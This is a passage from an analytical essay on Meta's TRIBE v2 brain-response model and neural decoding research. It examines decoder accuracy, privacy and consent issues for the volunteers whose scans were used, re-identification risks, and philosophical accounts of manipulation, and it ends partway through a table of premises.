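Physics World reported on a decoder from the University of Texas at Austin that reconstructs continuous language from fMRI. *The Capacity of Thought* (Suvakovic and Grant-Richards, 2026) improves a decoding method from the same line of research. In that method, a language model generates candidate words and an encoding model helps select among them. For one volunteer, the improved version scored 0.20 on a standard measure of word overlap, where 1 is a perfect match.

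They built a second decoder around a newer language model. It picked the right passage out of 100 about 43% of the time, compared with 1% by chance. Then they replaced all the brain readings with zeros and got almost the same score. Almost all of the score had come from the language model's prior rather than the scans, so any report of successful mind reading needs a check like this one.

So far, TRIBE v2 has contributed to decoding most directly by helping to train decoders, which usually need many hours of scans from the person they will be used on. In *Boosting Brain-to-Image Decoding with TRIBE v2 Data Augmentation*, Meta's researchers used TRIBE v2 to predict responses to extra pictures and added these synthetic scans to the real ones from eight volunteers. They tested whether the decoder, given a new real scan, would rank the right picture among its ten best guesses. When real scans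 were scarce, the synthetic ones improved accuracy by up to 68%. On one dataset, a simple decoder matched its full performance with about 4 hours of a person's scans instead of 13, and on the other with about 7 instead of 10. With a more powerful decoder, the synthetic scans reduced the scanning time needed by only about a tenth.

Decoders trained only on synthetic scans performed at chance or slightly above it, and even they needed a real scan to decode. So TRIBE v2 makes it easier to decode a person's brain scans, but it doesn't help read the mind of someone who has never been scanned.

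Someone who agrees to be scanned while looking at landscapes can't assume that a decoder will recognise only landscapes. In *Concept Generalization in Visual Brain Decoding via Encoder-Generated fMRI*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) used a different encoding model from TRIBE v2 and adapted it to each volunteer. They removed every picture of one kind of object, such as animals, from a volunteer's training data, then tested how well decoders could reconstruct such pictures from that volunteer's scans. The right object appeared in 44% of reconstructions by one decoder, MindEye2, when it had trained on such pictures and in 10% when it had not. Adding synthetic scans generated by the encoding model raised the 10% to 29%.

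Decoders may also be growing less dependent on training data from the person being scanned. *Many Brains, One Geometry* (2026) tested a picture decoder on seven datasets from volunteers it had not been trained on, without adjusting it to any of them. Performance improved on all seven, by 11% to 92%, as the researchers added more training datasets from other people. A decoder that works on strangers would remove one practical protection, the hours of cooperation needed to calibrate it, though it would still need a scan of the stranger's brain.

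### What decoders could recover by late 2026

Brain2Qwerty v2, Meta's own decoder, uses magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the faint magnetic fields that neurons produce outside the skull and is far faster than fMRI. In *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Levy and colleagues (2026) recorded nine people for ten hours each while they typed a total of 22,000 sentences. On average, the system got 39% of the words wrong.

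According to The Decoder's *Meta's non-invasive brain-to-text AI is closing the gap with surgical implants*, the volunteers heard a sentence, paused, and typed it without seeing the text on a screen. The error rate for the best participant was 22%, and 47% of that person's sentences had at most one wrong word. Surgical implants get fewer than 2% of words wrong when decoding typing. Meta's *From Brain Waves to Words* (2026) describes the system as capable of real-time decoding, but according to The Decoder it can't yet do this.

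The usable signal comes mainly from the motor cortex, which controls the fingers. When the first Brain2Qwerty made a mistake, it tended to choose a key near the right one, according to Live Science's *New AI model converts your thought into full written speech*. This suggests that it was largely reading finger movements. The system recovers text that a person is deliberately typing, so its error rate is weak evidence of how well it could read thoughts that someone keeps to themselves. The Next Web (2026) pointed out that learning from typing is also a problem for Meta's medical aims, because the system's intended users cannot type.

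Participants don't need to move if surgeons implant the sensors. After as few as 30 calibration sentences, Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis*, decoded the finger movements that two people with paralysis were attempting. But these participants were also trying to communicate.

Brain2Qwerty v2 depends heavily on a language model, which cut the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but slightly raised the share of wrong characters. When the brain signal is poor, the language model fills in fluent text. For the participant with the worst results, "cars are not allowed on this road" came out as "had she not fallen down the stairs". Such errors raise a different concern from exposure, because an employer or court that trusted the decoder could attribute to someone a thought they never had.

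Still, the brain signal matters. *Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (2026) reports a test in which researchers replaced the recordings with artificial signals that kept only the timing. The first Brain2Qwerty's character accuracy fell from 34.9% to 6.8%, with chance at about 3.5%. In this kind of test, decoders of heard words could still get some answers right from timing alone.

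Results for heard words vary widely with the method and the task. A team led by Meta's d'Ascoli used EEG and MEG recordings of 723 people who were listening or reading (*Towards decoding individual words from non invasive brain recordings*, 2025). At best, the team's decoder ranked the right word in its top ten out of 250 candidates 37% of the time, compared with 4% by chance. Yang and Duan, in *Technical Report on RUNE* (2026), reached 64% on a different top-ten test with MEG, about 17 percentage points above an earlier system. *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) reported a top-ten accuracy of only 6% with about four hours of fMRI data per person, though its decoder chose among far more candidates.

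The equipment needed to decode brain activity currently protects privacy better than the decoders' inaccuracy does. Gadget Review's *Meta's New AI System Translates Brain Activity to Text with 80% Accuracy* reports that an MEG scanner costs $2 million and weighs half a ton. The scanner also needs a magnetically shielded room. The article quotes Jean-Rémi King, who leads Meta's brain research, as saying the effort is "not at all towards products". EEG is much cheaper and more portable, but *Brain-to-text decoding*, by Levy, Zhang and colleagues, reports that the first version of Brain2Qwerty got 67% of characters wrong with EEG, compared with 32% with MEG.

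Neither barrier is permanent. Brain2Qwerty v2's accuracy was still rising as the researchers added data, and The Decoder reports that it performed nearly as well with half the sensors, which is encouraging for other engineers developing portable MEG equipment. Someone worried about Meta reading minds in ten years has more reason to follow Brain2Qwerty than TRIBE v2, although Meta presents the two as parts of one research programme.

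### Fitting the model to one person

Ana's scan, used so far to decode a single moment, could also be used to adapt TRIBE v2 to her, so that the model predicts her brain responses instead of the average person's. D'Ascoli and colleagues fine-tuned the model this way for their test volunteers. They retrained the whole model in one pass on half of each person's recording, at most an hour of data, and tested it on the other half.

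The adapted model scored two to four times higher than a linear model trained from scratch on the same hour of scans. This shows how little data TRIBE v2 needs. But linear models do badly with so short a recording, so personal predictions aren't necessarily two to four times better than the ready-made average.

The privacy argument still applies to a model fine-tuned on Ana's scans, because its weights depend on how her own brain responded and its predictions are about her. Whoever holds the model can estimate her response to a thousand new films without asking her back or telling her. She may have consented to an hour in the scanner with certain clips in mind, and that consent doesn't obviously cover predictions about everything she might ever watch.

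The scan can be even shorter. Moussa and Toneva designed their speech model, RABBiT, to add a personal correction to a prediction shared by all listeners. To fit it to a new listener, they adjust only the correction, which has about 115,000 numbers instead of the roughly 200 million in a conventional personal model. Five minutes of scanning were enough to improve the predictions. After ten minutes, the gains were largest in the higher-order language regions, where people's responses differ most. The differences between people are therefore partly stable patterns that a model can learn.

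The scan can also be made while the person is at rest, without a film. *Rest2Visual* (2025) describes a model that predicts a person's response to a picture from the picture and a scan of that person at rest. The predictions became far less accurate when the researchers replaced the resting scan with noise, so the model was using the scan. In principle, a scan that a hospital or laboratory made for another purpose could be enough to personalise predictions.

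Even after fine-tuning, TRIBE v2 leaves much of a person's brain response unpredicted, and it predicts group averages better than individual responses. Part of the difference comes from scanner noise, and part from Ana's state that day. A model fitted in March has no information about the argument she had this morning or whether she is paying attention.

It is also unclear how much a personal brain model reveals about the person. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (Chong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied eight people, each with an encoding model trained on their own brain responses to about 9,000 pictures. Each person had also arranged the same 100 pictures by how similar they seemed. The study found no sign that people with similar brain models judged the pictures similarly. Differences between the models correlated strongly with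 differences between the brain scans (0.82), but not with differences in judgment (−0.03).

A generic model of picture similarity, built without anyone's brain data, matched an individual's judgments slightly better than that individual's own brain model did (0.245 against about 0.19). The study covered only eight people and one sorting task, so a larger study might find a link that this one missed. The individual brain models mostly captured how one visual cortex differs from another, although people tend to assume that such a model must capture how a person sees the world. Those differences are information about the person, but few people would worry about keeping them private.

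### Whether behaviour could take the place of a scan

Almost none of Meta's users have given it a brain scan, but the company has records of what they watch, click and write. The privacy concern that would affect the most people is that these records could replace the scan. Ana's viewing history shows how her tastes differ from the average. Perhaps a system could turn that history into the kind of personal correction that RABBiT learns from brain scans, and so predict her brain responses without measuring them.

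Testing this would require a group of people with both brain scans and behavioural records. Researchers would use some of these people's data to learn how the records relate to the scans. They would then predict the other people's scans from their records alone and check whether those predictions were more accurate than the group average. Nobody appears to have published such a result for TRIBE v2 or any similar model.

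Related research offers hints about what a model could reveal about a particular person. According to IBM Think, researchers who lack brain recordings sometimes try to estimate a person's brain activity from demographics or basic physiological markers. The article presents this as a way to produce hypotheses for laboratory testing and gives no accuracy figures. *Neural network-based encoding in free-viewing fMRI with gaze-aware models* (2026) describes encoding models that account for where each viewer was looking, which a headset could record. But those viewers were in a scanner, and the places where the models worked best varied considerably between people.

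Chong and colleagues came closest, but their result is discouraging for the argument. They took brain models that had already trained on hours of each person's scans and adjusted them using that person's arrangement of the 100 pictures, a 45-minute task. Each model's agreement with the person's judgments of other pictures roughly doubled on average, from 0.192 to 0.377, but its accuracy at predicting the person's brain activity fell by an average of 9.2%.

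Predicting behaviour from behaviour is easier. In the experiment with faces, about 20 trials gave nearly all the benefit of knowing the individual. A company that wants to know what Ana will watch next can use her viewing history directly. Predicting her brain activity from that history first couldn't add any facts about her, though it might make some easier to extract. For example, scans of other people could conceivably show that viewers who linger on certain clips tend to respond to them with fear, and a company could then apply that pattern to Ana. This is the best case for the behavioural route, but it's speculation, and Ana's protection against it would depend on who can use her viewing history.

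Meta's wristband, the Neural Band, often comes up in discussions of this question, partly because of its name. It measures electromyography (EMG), the electrical activity of muscles, so that a wearer can control a device with small hand movements. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) puts its capacity at 8 to 12 bits per second, compared with about 1 for recording the brain through the skull. That rate is good for commands, and it is high because the signal comes from muscles. A host on the podcast Limitless said that Meta was working on wrist and heart devices that could interpret everything the wearer is thinking and choose content accordingly, but he offered no evidence. A record of someone's hand movements may be sensitive, as many behavioural records are, but it doesn't show how their brain responds to a film.

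A wearable EEG sensor would reveal more about a particular person than TRIBE v2. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) used EEG to infer which way each of ten participants leaned on a two-way preference, and did better than chance for all ten. Performance was limited without calibration to the wearer. The study measured the participants' own brain activity and did not use TRIBE v2.

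Meta already gets far more personal information by simpler means. In September 2026 it launched Muse, an assistant that can fill out forms, negotiate and answer emails for its users. Fried reported in *Meta needs you to believe it cares about privacy* (2026) that by default Meta may use people's interactions with Muse to train its AI models, though they can turn this off. Mark Zuckerberg has promised a fully private mode that even Meta could not see into, and Muse won't feed targeted advertising in the way the company's other services do. Fried nevertheless said years of data collection had left a "trust gap". The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was harsher, reporting in *Meta's Mass Data Collection Is Not A-Muse-ing* that many people suspected Muse was another way to gather as much personal data as possible.

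On 23 November Montana's attorney general, Austin Knudsen, announced that he was leading a multistate investigation of Muse. MadRobot's *Montana leads a multi-state probe into Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) says the investigation followed reports that the assistant builds profiles of its users and may have shown some of them other people's bank balances. Knudsen's office has demanded documents on any profile created "for every person in the user's life", which would include people who have never used Muse. These are allegations, and the investigation has only begun.

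None of these accounts connects Muse with TRIBE v2, but they help explain why a promise from Meta to keep the two apart would not reassure everyone. They also show that a company hardly needs a brain model to learn private facts. If Ana asks Muse to answer an email from her father about the separation, Meta's systems process a fact that no prediction from TRIBE v2 could have revealed.

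## The volunteers whose brain scans were used

TRIBE v2 reveals nothing about Ana, partly because it wasn't built from scans of her brain. The 25 people whose scans trained the model are in a different position, as are, to some extent, the 695 whose scans Meta's team used to test it. Most of them were scanned years before the model existed, by researchers with no connection to Meta.

### Who ran the scans

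The brain scans used for TRIBE v2 all came from eight collections in the published literature, and d'Ascoli and colleagues cite the team behind each in their paper. Meta did not scan anyone itself for the model. Hollow Labs wrongly wrote in a blog post called *TRIBE v2* that the company had "collected over 1,000 hours of fMRI recordings from 720 healthy volunteers". The mistake is understandable, because Meta's announcement mentioned a "massive dataset" of volunteers without crediting anyone else for it.

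Courtois NeuroMod, the collection that supplied nearly 60% of the training hours, comes from the research centre of a geriatric institute in Montreal and was paid for by a private foundation. *CNeuroMod Data Collection Complete* (Boyle, Pinsard and Bellec, 2025) describes six volunteers who were aged 31 to 47 when they joined in 2018. Over five years, they watched films and *Friends*, listened to stories, memorised pictures and played video games in the scanner. TRIBE v2 uses only the data from the films and *Friends*.

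The podcast recordings come from LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023), in *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*. Most of that team worked at the University of Texas at Austin, which also produced the language decoder discussed earlier. Among the test collections, Nastase, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *The “Narratives” fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension*, published the spoken-story scans from a group centred on Princeton. The Human Connectome Project is largely a creation of the US National Institutes of Health. (d'Ascoli and colleagues give its share of the test volunteers as 176 in one place and 167 in another.)

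### What the Montreal volunteers agreed to

Courtois NeuroMod's *Information and Consent Form* (2019) told volunteers that the researchers planned to use images of their brains to help train an artificial system to behave in a more flexible, "human-like manner". The four people who matter most to TRIBE v2 were NeuroMod volunteers, so they had agreed to AI training.

The same form contains promises that are hard to reconcile with a public download. The researchers promised volunteers that they would still own their data, that nobody would sell it, and that it would "only be used for research purposes". Only researchers who belonged to the NeuroMod database would receive it, and only after an ethics committee had approved their project. The researchers also warned that the results could lead to commercial products, and that volunteers would still be paid only $50 or $100 a visit.

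Putting scans on the open internet goes well beyond those terms, so some volunteers must have agreed to it separately. According to an older version of Courtois NeuroMod's *Access to Data*, three of the six had "chosen to openly share their data". By 2025 four had done so, and Boyle and colleagues report that their scans carry a CC0 dedication, which gives up control over who uses the data and for what. Access to the full set of six still requires an application.

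D'Ascoli and colleagues trained TRIBE v2 on the four volunteers whose scans were publicly available and left out the other two because their scans were not.

It is less clear what the four volunteers were told when they agreed. Their scans are available through the portal of the Canadian Open Neuroscience Platform (CONP). *The CONP Consent Guide* (Knoppers, Beauvais and colleagues, 2023) sets out the terms volunteers should accept before researchers share their data openly. The guide's terms differ from the 2019 form on nearly every point relevant to Meta.

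| | NeuroMod form, 2019 | Platform's guide, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets the data | Member researchers, after ethics review of each project | Anyone with internet access |
| Commercial use | Research use only, though results may lead to products | Volunteers must accept it |
| Withdrawal | No new projects once a volunteer objects | Impossible for data already shared |
| Being identified | Codes replace names; not among the listed risks | A low risk that volunteers must accept |

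The guide is binding only for data on the platform's own server. It is a recommendation for data that the portal lists but somebody else stores. The four volunteers may have explicitly accepted commercial use, or they may have agreed to something vaguer. The licence is also confusing. PennLINC's *Neural Modelling*, an entry in a University of Pennsylvania catalogue, lists NeuroMod under a licence that forbids commercial use, but also notes that four people shared their data without restriction. The project's own statement deserves more weight, but a volunteer who had read the catalogue could reasonably think that companies were not allowed to use the data.

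### Consent in the test collections

*The neural basis of naturalistic semantic and social cognition*, a later study that reused the film scans in the Naturalistic Neuroimaging Database, reports that University College London's ethics committee approved the project and that the volunteers agreed in writing to have their anonymised data shared. The scans are on OpenNeuro, a public archive. *The OpenNeuro resource for sharing of neuroscience data* explains that the archive's default terms, again CC0, don't restrict who can use the data or how. A company can therefore use the scans without asking permission, though the volunteers may not have expected this when they agreed to sharing.

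OpenNeuro's *User Guide* excludes any dataset that falls under the GDPR, the European data protection law. Yet the London team published its database there in 2020, when the law still applied in Britain. This is probably because the team had anonymised the scans, and the GDPR doesn't cover anonymous data. That explanation depends on how well the team anonymised them.

*Le Petit Prince multilingual naturalistic fMRI corpus* reports 49 English speakers, 35 Chinese speakers and 28 French speakers in the audiobook collection. The English and Chinese speakers were paid volunteers who gave written consent under the rules of Cornell University and Jiangsu Normal University. This shows that they agreed to be scanned, but not what they had heard about AI, companies or later reuse, which a general statement of consent in a scientific paper can rarely show.

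The TRIBE v2 paper doesn't discuss consent in any of the eight collections. In Canada, according to *Open sharing of data at a Canadian neuroscience institute*, an ethics board must review the reuse of research data even if the data came from abroad. A CC0 release doesn't impose that duty on a laboratory in Paris that downloads the files.

### Putting a name to a brain scan

Besides the functional scans, researchers usually take a structural scan, a detailed picture of the head that helps them align the brain with a standard map. The scan also captures the skin, so software can reconstruct the volunteer's face from it.

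In *Identification of Anonymous MRI Research Participants with Face-Recognition Software*, Schwarz, Kremers and colleagues (2019) photographed 84 volunteers, reconstructed faces from the volunteers' head scans and gave both to face-recognition software. The software ranked the right person first for 70 of the 84 (83%).

The standard defence is to delete the face from the scan. OpenNeuro requires uploaders to do this or to obtain each volunteer's explicit consent to leave it in, and Courtois NeuroMod removes the face, teeth and ears. Deletion makes volunteers much harder to identify, but not impossible. In *Changing the face of neuroimaging research* (2021), Schwarz and colleagues matched 97% of 157 volunteers to their photographs before removing faces, and 28% to 38% after using popular face-removal programs. The correct photograph was always among a small set of candidates, so finding a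 match among the photographs of a whole city would be much harder.

Deleting faces doesn't prevent the second method, which uses the functional scan. Finn, Shen and colleagues (2015), in *Functional connectome fingerprinting*, tested it on 126 people from the Human Connectome Project, the source of some of TRIBE v2's test scans. For each person, they calculated how closely activity in every pair of brain regions rose and fell together. They then compared each person's pattern from one day with everyone's patterns from another day and picked the closest match. This identified the right person 93% to 94% of the time when both scans were taken at rest, and 54% to 87% of the time when one or both were taken during a task. Guessing would succeed less than 1% of the time.

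Fingerprinting of this kind links one scan to another, so it identifies someone only if the second scan already has a name attached. A hospital or another laboratory might hold such a scan, but a stranger almost certainly doesn't. However, there are only six NeuroMod volunteers, their age range and sexes are public, and they visited a Montreal scanner about once a week for five years, so a former colleague might be able to identify one of them without any software.

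In their model wording for consent forms, Knoppers and colleagues call the chance of identification extremely small and suggest that researchers consider giving a figure, such as "less than 1%". This could be consistent with a success rate of 83% for someone who has the photographs and has decided to try, because the lower figure presumably allows for the likelihood that nobody will. But they also acknowledge that future technology may create new ways of linking data to people, which could affect their insurance or employment. Nobody can recall data that is already public, so the volunteers also bear the risk from methods that don't exist yet.

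### What the published weights add

The 25 training volunteers' personal final layers contain roughly 590 million numbers in total. During training, each volunteer also had a shorter list of numbers, called a subject embedding, that identified whose scan the transformer was predicting.

d'Ascoli and colleagues do not say whether the file Meta published still contains these personal parts. The version that Brain Encoding Response Generator distributes gives users no way to select a person, but unused layers could still be sitting in the file. Anyone who has downloaded it can check, because 590 million extra numbers are hard to miss.

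If the personal layers are there, a user with some skill could predict how a particular volunteer's brain would respond to any film. The user could also try to identify a volunteer by taking a named person's scan, running the clip that person was watching through all 25 layers, and checking whether one predicted the scan unusually well. The study by Chong and colleagues described earlier suggests this could work, since differences between people's brain models closely tracked differences between their scans. The layers could not be used to reconstruct a volunteer's face, because Meta's team trained them only on functional readings.

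If the layers are gone, the shared "unseen subject" layer remains, and an attacker could still try membership inference, which means working out whether a person's data was in the training set. A model often fits its training examples better than new ones, so a surprisingly accurate prediction suggests that the person's data was included. Blending 25 people makes this harder, but the blend is uneven, with each NeuroMod volunteer supplying about 15% of the training hours. d'Ascoli and colleagues report no test of whether the model's weights reveal membership or traits such as age and sex.

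Even so, the weights probably add little to the danger these people already face. An attacker needs a named scan for either method, and someone who has one can compare it directly with the NeuroMod recordings, which are public and contain far more detail than any layer fitted to them. Revealing that someone took part would also do fairly little harm, because the volunteers were healthy. The harm would be serious with a model trained on patients, where revealing participation would amount to revealing a diagnosis, and d'Ascoli and colleagues say they want future models to include clinical pathology.

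The weights matter more if the original scans disappear. If a NeuroMod volunteer changed her mind and the project took her recordings down, whatever TRIBE v2 had learned from her would remain in every copy of the model. Meta could fairly easily leave her out of the next version, since training takes about a day on a single graphics processor once software has converted the clips into numerical descriptions. The new version would probably be somewhat less accurate, and the old one would stay on other people's computers.

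When Meta's team fine-tuned TRIBE v2 on the test volunteers' scans, it created a smaller personal layer of about 2.6 million numbers for each volunteer. The company has therefore made personal brain models of hundreds of people who had volunteered for another group's study.

### Open science and a company's products

The case for sharing scans openly is strong, as TRIBE v2 shows. Meta's team used 1,118 hours of recordings without scanning anyone. Because much of the data is public, outsiders can check the team's results and build on them. By the end of April 2026, researchers at IMT Atlantique and the University of Montreal had released *Functional gradient of brain and neuroAI activity in four movies* (2026), a dataset made by applying TRIBE v2 to NeuroMod's film material. Closing the archives would also hurt universities more than Meta, which could afford to scan its own volunteers.

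Participants also seem to like sharing their data. At one Canadian neuroscience institute, more than 98% of 2,912 people who had the option agreed to let researchers keep their data for unspecified future use, and it would be patronising to assume they didn't mean it.

Meta published TRIBE v2 as a research model, and there is no evidence that the company has put it into a product. The NeuroMod volunteers had also read that commercial products might follow. Critics could still object that agreeing to help science is different from agreeing to help a technology company build products, but this objection is weak against TRIBE v2 in its current form.

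The objection would be stronger if Meta ever used the model, or a successor, to choose advertisements. The non-commercial licence on the weights restricts the people who download them but wouldn't normally bind Meta, which owns them. CC0 on the scans wouldn't prevent that use either. Knoppers and colleagues suggest that researchers mention new therapeutics, diagnostic tests and software as examples of commercial products. A volunteer who agreed with those in mind could fairly say that she hadn't pictured a tool for holding people's attention, even though "software" covers it.

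The usual safeguards for brain data would do little for a volunteer who objected to how her scans were used, rather than to a loss of privacy, because they deal almost entirely with exposure. Better anonymisation would hide who she is, but it wouldn't change what her scans had helped to make.

Registered access, which NeuroMod already uses for the data from its full set of six volunteers, comes closer. According to the older access page, researchers had to describe their planned analyses, get a committee's approval, and have a representative of an academic institution sign. Such a committee could reject a project that the volunteers would not recognise as research. The process adds delay and paperwork, but it doesn't necessarily prevent good research. Moussa and Toneva apparently trained RABBiT on data from all six volunteers, so the application process doesn't seem to have held them back.

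## What manipulation means, and the argument that the model enables it

Anyone who accuses TRIBE v2 of enabling manipulation needs some way to tell manipulation from acceptable influence, and philosophers disagree about how to draw that distinction. Trying to hold people's attention isn't enough to count as manipulation, since teachers and novelists do it too, though a volunteer might still dislike the thought of her scans helping Meta do it.

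### Persuasion, coercion and nudging

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She might argue that customers shop later in summer, so the staff would earn more commission, or she might offer overtime pay. Both count as persuasion, because she appeals openly to what the staff want and leaves the decision to them. If she threatens to sack anyone who refuses, she is coercing them. They know what she is doing, but she has left them only one acceptable option. If she is bluffing and has no power to sack anyone, she is manipulating them, because they base their decision on a false belief that she gave them.

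A nudge changes how options appear without removing any or making them much more expensive. A cafeteria manager who puts the fruit at eye level is nudging customers to eat it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) gives the harder example of a surgeon who says an operation has a 90% survival rate, instead of a 10% fatality rate, so that patients are more likely to agree to it.

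Defenders of nudging say that the surgeon has to present the odds in some way. The encyclopedia's answer is that passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a job rival out of the door. The same answer applies to a social media company that defends its choices by saying something has to appear at the top of the feed.

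### Three accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions, which usually works by exploiting a weakness such as a bias or a passing mood. An influence can be open even if people don't understand the psychology behind it. For example, smokers who see a gruesome picture on a cigarette packet know roughly why it is there. But if the alcohol industry had secretly paid officials to require the pictures, hoping that smokers would take up drinking, the smokers would have good reason to feel manipulated. Someone must also intend the influence to be hidden. Targeting one person's weaknesses makes the manipulation worse but isn't essential to it.

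This definition doesn't easily cover guilt trips and nagging, because the target usually notices them. Susser and colleagues reply that someone who recognises a guilt trip and gives in was either coerced or acted on bad reasons. The reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

The philosopher Robert Noggle proposed a different account in 1996. On his account, a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of certain standards: beliefs should be true, attention should go to what matters for the decision, and emotions should fit the situation. Iago does this when he gives Othello false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls Noggle's account the most influential but argues that it fails.

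Susser and colleagues test Noggle's account on a man who loves martinis but shouldn't drink. If his friends openly parade martinis in front of him, they tempt him to fall short, but he knows what they are doing and can resist. If other friends secretly agree to post articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, they manipulate him into a better decision. In 2025, Noggle published a newer version of his account, which treats manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake. The mistake can be giving in to pressure against one's better judgement, so this version also covers nagging.

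Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. The standard example is a subliminal message that makes people buy Coke without knowing why, although such messages almost certainly don't have that power. Taken literally, the definition covers hardly anything, since even a man who gives in to a guilt trip has thought about it. A looser version, covering every influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, would count dressing smartly for a job interview as manipulation.

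### A film score, an advertisement and a campaign clip

A composer adds slow strings to a deathbed scene so that the audience will cry. The looser version of the bypassing account counts this as manipulation because the strings don't give anyone a reason to be sad, which suggests that this version is too loose. The composer isn't being manipulative by the other two accounts, because audiences know that film music is there to move them and sadness suits a death. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also allows that playing on emotions in drama can be manipulation without being wrong.

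A bank edits an advertisement for a savings account so that viewers can hardly look away. Viewers know the bank wants their money, so little about its influence is hidden. Noggle's account is more useful here, because whether the advertisement is manipulative depends on what the editing draws attention to. If a burst of colour keeps viewers' eyes on a smiling actor while a voice reads out the fees, they are attending to something irrelevant. The same burst of colour around the fees would help them decide. TRIBE v2 would be poor at telling these edits apart, because its predictions depend little on where things are on the screen.

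A candidate's team edits a clip about an old dam to make viewers afraid. The clip manipulates them if the dam is sound, but not if the dam is failing and the people downstream are complacent, because more fear then brings their emotions closer to what the situation warrants. Philosophers who take this approach disagree about whether a team that is honestly mistaken about the dam manipulates its viewers. In Noggle's 1996 version, the answer depends on whether the team thought the fear was excessive, while others hold that it depends on the actual state of the dam. TRIBE v2 can't help with this question, because it returns the same prediction for the clip whatever state the dam is in.

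Under the hidden-influence account, the clip is manipulative if voters misunderstand how the team is trying to influence them. Susser and colleagues apply this test to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that said it tailored advertisements to voters' personalities. They call its methods manipulative because voters were unlikely to know the advertisements were tailored to them. The released version of TRIBE v2 could not tailor advertisements this way because it predicts only an average response.

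### Facebook's emotional-contagion experiment

Meta itself provided a real case when it was still called Facebook. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014), in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, reported an experiment on 689,003 of its users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some users fewer of their friends' posts containing positive words in their News Feeds, and showed others fewer containing negative words. Each time a user loaded the feed, each post of the targeted kind had a chance of being left out, fixed for that user at between 10% and 90%. Control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. The researchers then counted the emotional words in what the users themselves wrote.

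| Posts withheld | Change in users' positive words | Change in users' negative words |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | −0.1 percentage points (d = 0.02) | +0.04 points (d = 0.001) |
| Negative | +0.06 points (d = 0.008) | −0.07 points (d = 0.02) |

A change of 0.1 percentage points is one word in a thousand. The figure d is the difference between two groups' averages, measured in standard deviations. Suppose someone compared a user who had been shown fewer positive posts with one from the control group, and guessed that the first was whichever wrote fewer positive words. With a d of 0.02 and bell-shaped distributions, the guess would be right about 50.6% of the time.

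Kramer and colleagues argued that small effects matter at Facebook's scale. They estimated that even an effect size of d = 0.001 would have meant hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day in early 2013. They also noted that their intervention was mild and that a stronger one might have had a larger effect. But they measured the words people wrote, not how people felt, and a tiny change in what many people write is much less serious than making a smaller number of people miserable.

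The researchers said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. But Verma, the journal's editor-in-chief, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that Facebook's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of informed consent and letting people opt out. He added that a private company had no obligation to follow the US rules on research with human subjects, and that the journal's editors had considered it appropriate to publish the paper.

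The experiment's method was manipulative by the hidden-influence account, since users could not know that a friend's good news was missing because it was good. It also fits the bypassing account, because emotional contagion works without deliberation. Whether it was manipulative on Noggle's account is less certain, because feeling low after reading friends' sad posts is a fitting response, although a filtered feed gives a misleading picture of how those friends are doing. The experiment is good evidence that Facebook could hide an influence from hundreds of thousands of people, but weak evidence that the influence affected any of them much.

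### Whether using a brain model makes an influence manipulative

Some philosophers doubt that any definition of manipulation will cover every case. Anne Barnhill, quoted in the encyclopedia, suggests that people working in applied ethics should identify the feature of an influence that prompts the complaint and ask whether that feature is a problem. With TRIBE v2, the feature is using predicted brain responses to choose what people see.

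Suppose the candidate's team has two versions of the clip about the dam, and would choose the second whether it relied on the editor's instinct, a focus group or TRIBE v2. Voters see the same clip however the team chose it, so the effect on their judgement is the same. If manipulation consists in what happens to the voters, using a brain model doesn't change whether the clip is manipulative.

TRIBE v2 could matter if manipulation depends on the influencer's attitude. According to Michael Klenk, manipulators are careless influencers, who disregard whether their method shows people any reason to do what the influencer wants. A team that keeps whichever version of a message produces the highest predicted response, without caring why, fits this description. So does a team that keeps whichever version gets the most clicks, without caring why.

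The choice of method could also matter if the influence works only while people are unaware of it. Researchers could test this by showing the clip to some viewers with a notice explaining how the team chose it, and to others without the notice. If the notice removed the effect, the effect depended on concealment. Disclosure wouldn't solve everything, though, because viewers who know a clip is meant to frighten them may still end up more afraid of a structurally sound dam than they should be.

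Susser and colleagues count an attempt as manipulation only if it succeeds, which is often impossible to check from outside. They therefore also use the term "manipulative practices" for strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. By that standard, tuning a clip with TRIBE v2 is a manipulative practice only if there is good reason to expect the tuning to work.

### The worry as a six-step argument

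The public worry usually comes in a more compressed form. Fakewhale's *The Gap Between the Promise of a “Digital Twin” of the Brain* (2026) reports critics' fear of a "dopamine machine" that amplifies addiction and polarisation. The commentator samanthamaeer, in *What a Difference a Day Makes*, writes that TRIBE v2 gives Meta a tool to predict engagement "at the neurological level". The full argument needs six premises:

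1. TRIBE v2 predicts how people's brains respond to content.
2. Those predictions track what people attend to, feel, believe or do.
3. They add something to what clicks and viewing time already tell a platform.
4. Someone can select or alter content to raise the predicted responses.
5. Doing so would bypass people's judgement.
6. Someone with a large audience has a motive to do it and is free to do it.

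If all six are true, the model lets someone manipulate a large number of people in a way that they otherwise could not.

| Premise | What would confirm it | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predictions match scans of new people watching the kind of content found in feeds | Predictions match scans only for films, stories and laboratory material |
| 2 | Predictions made in advance agree with what viewers later remember, feel, believe or buy | Large studies of new material find no agreement |
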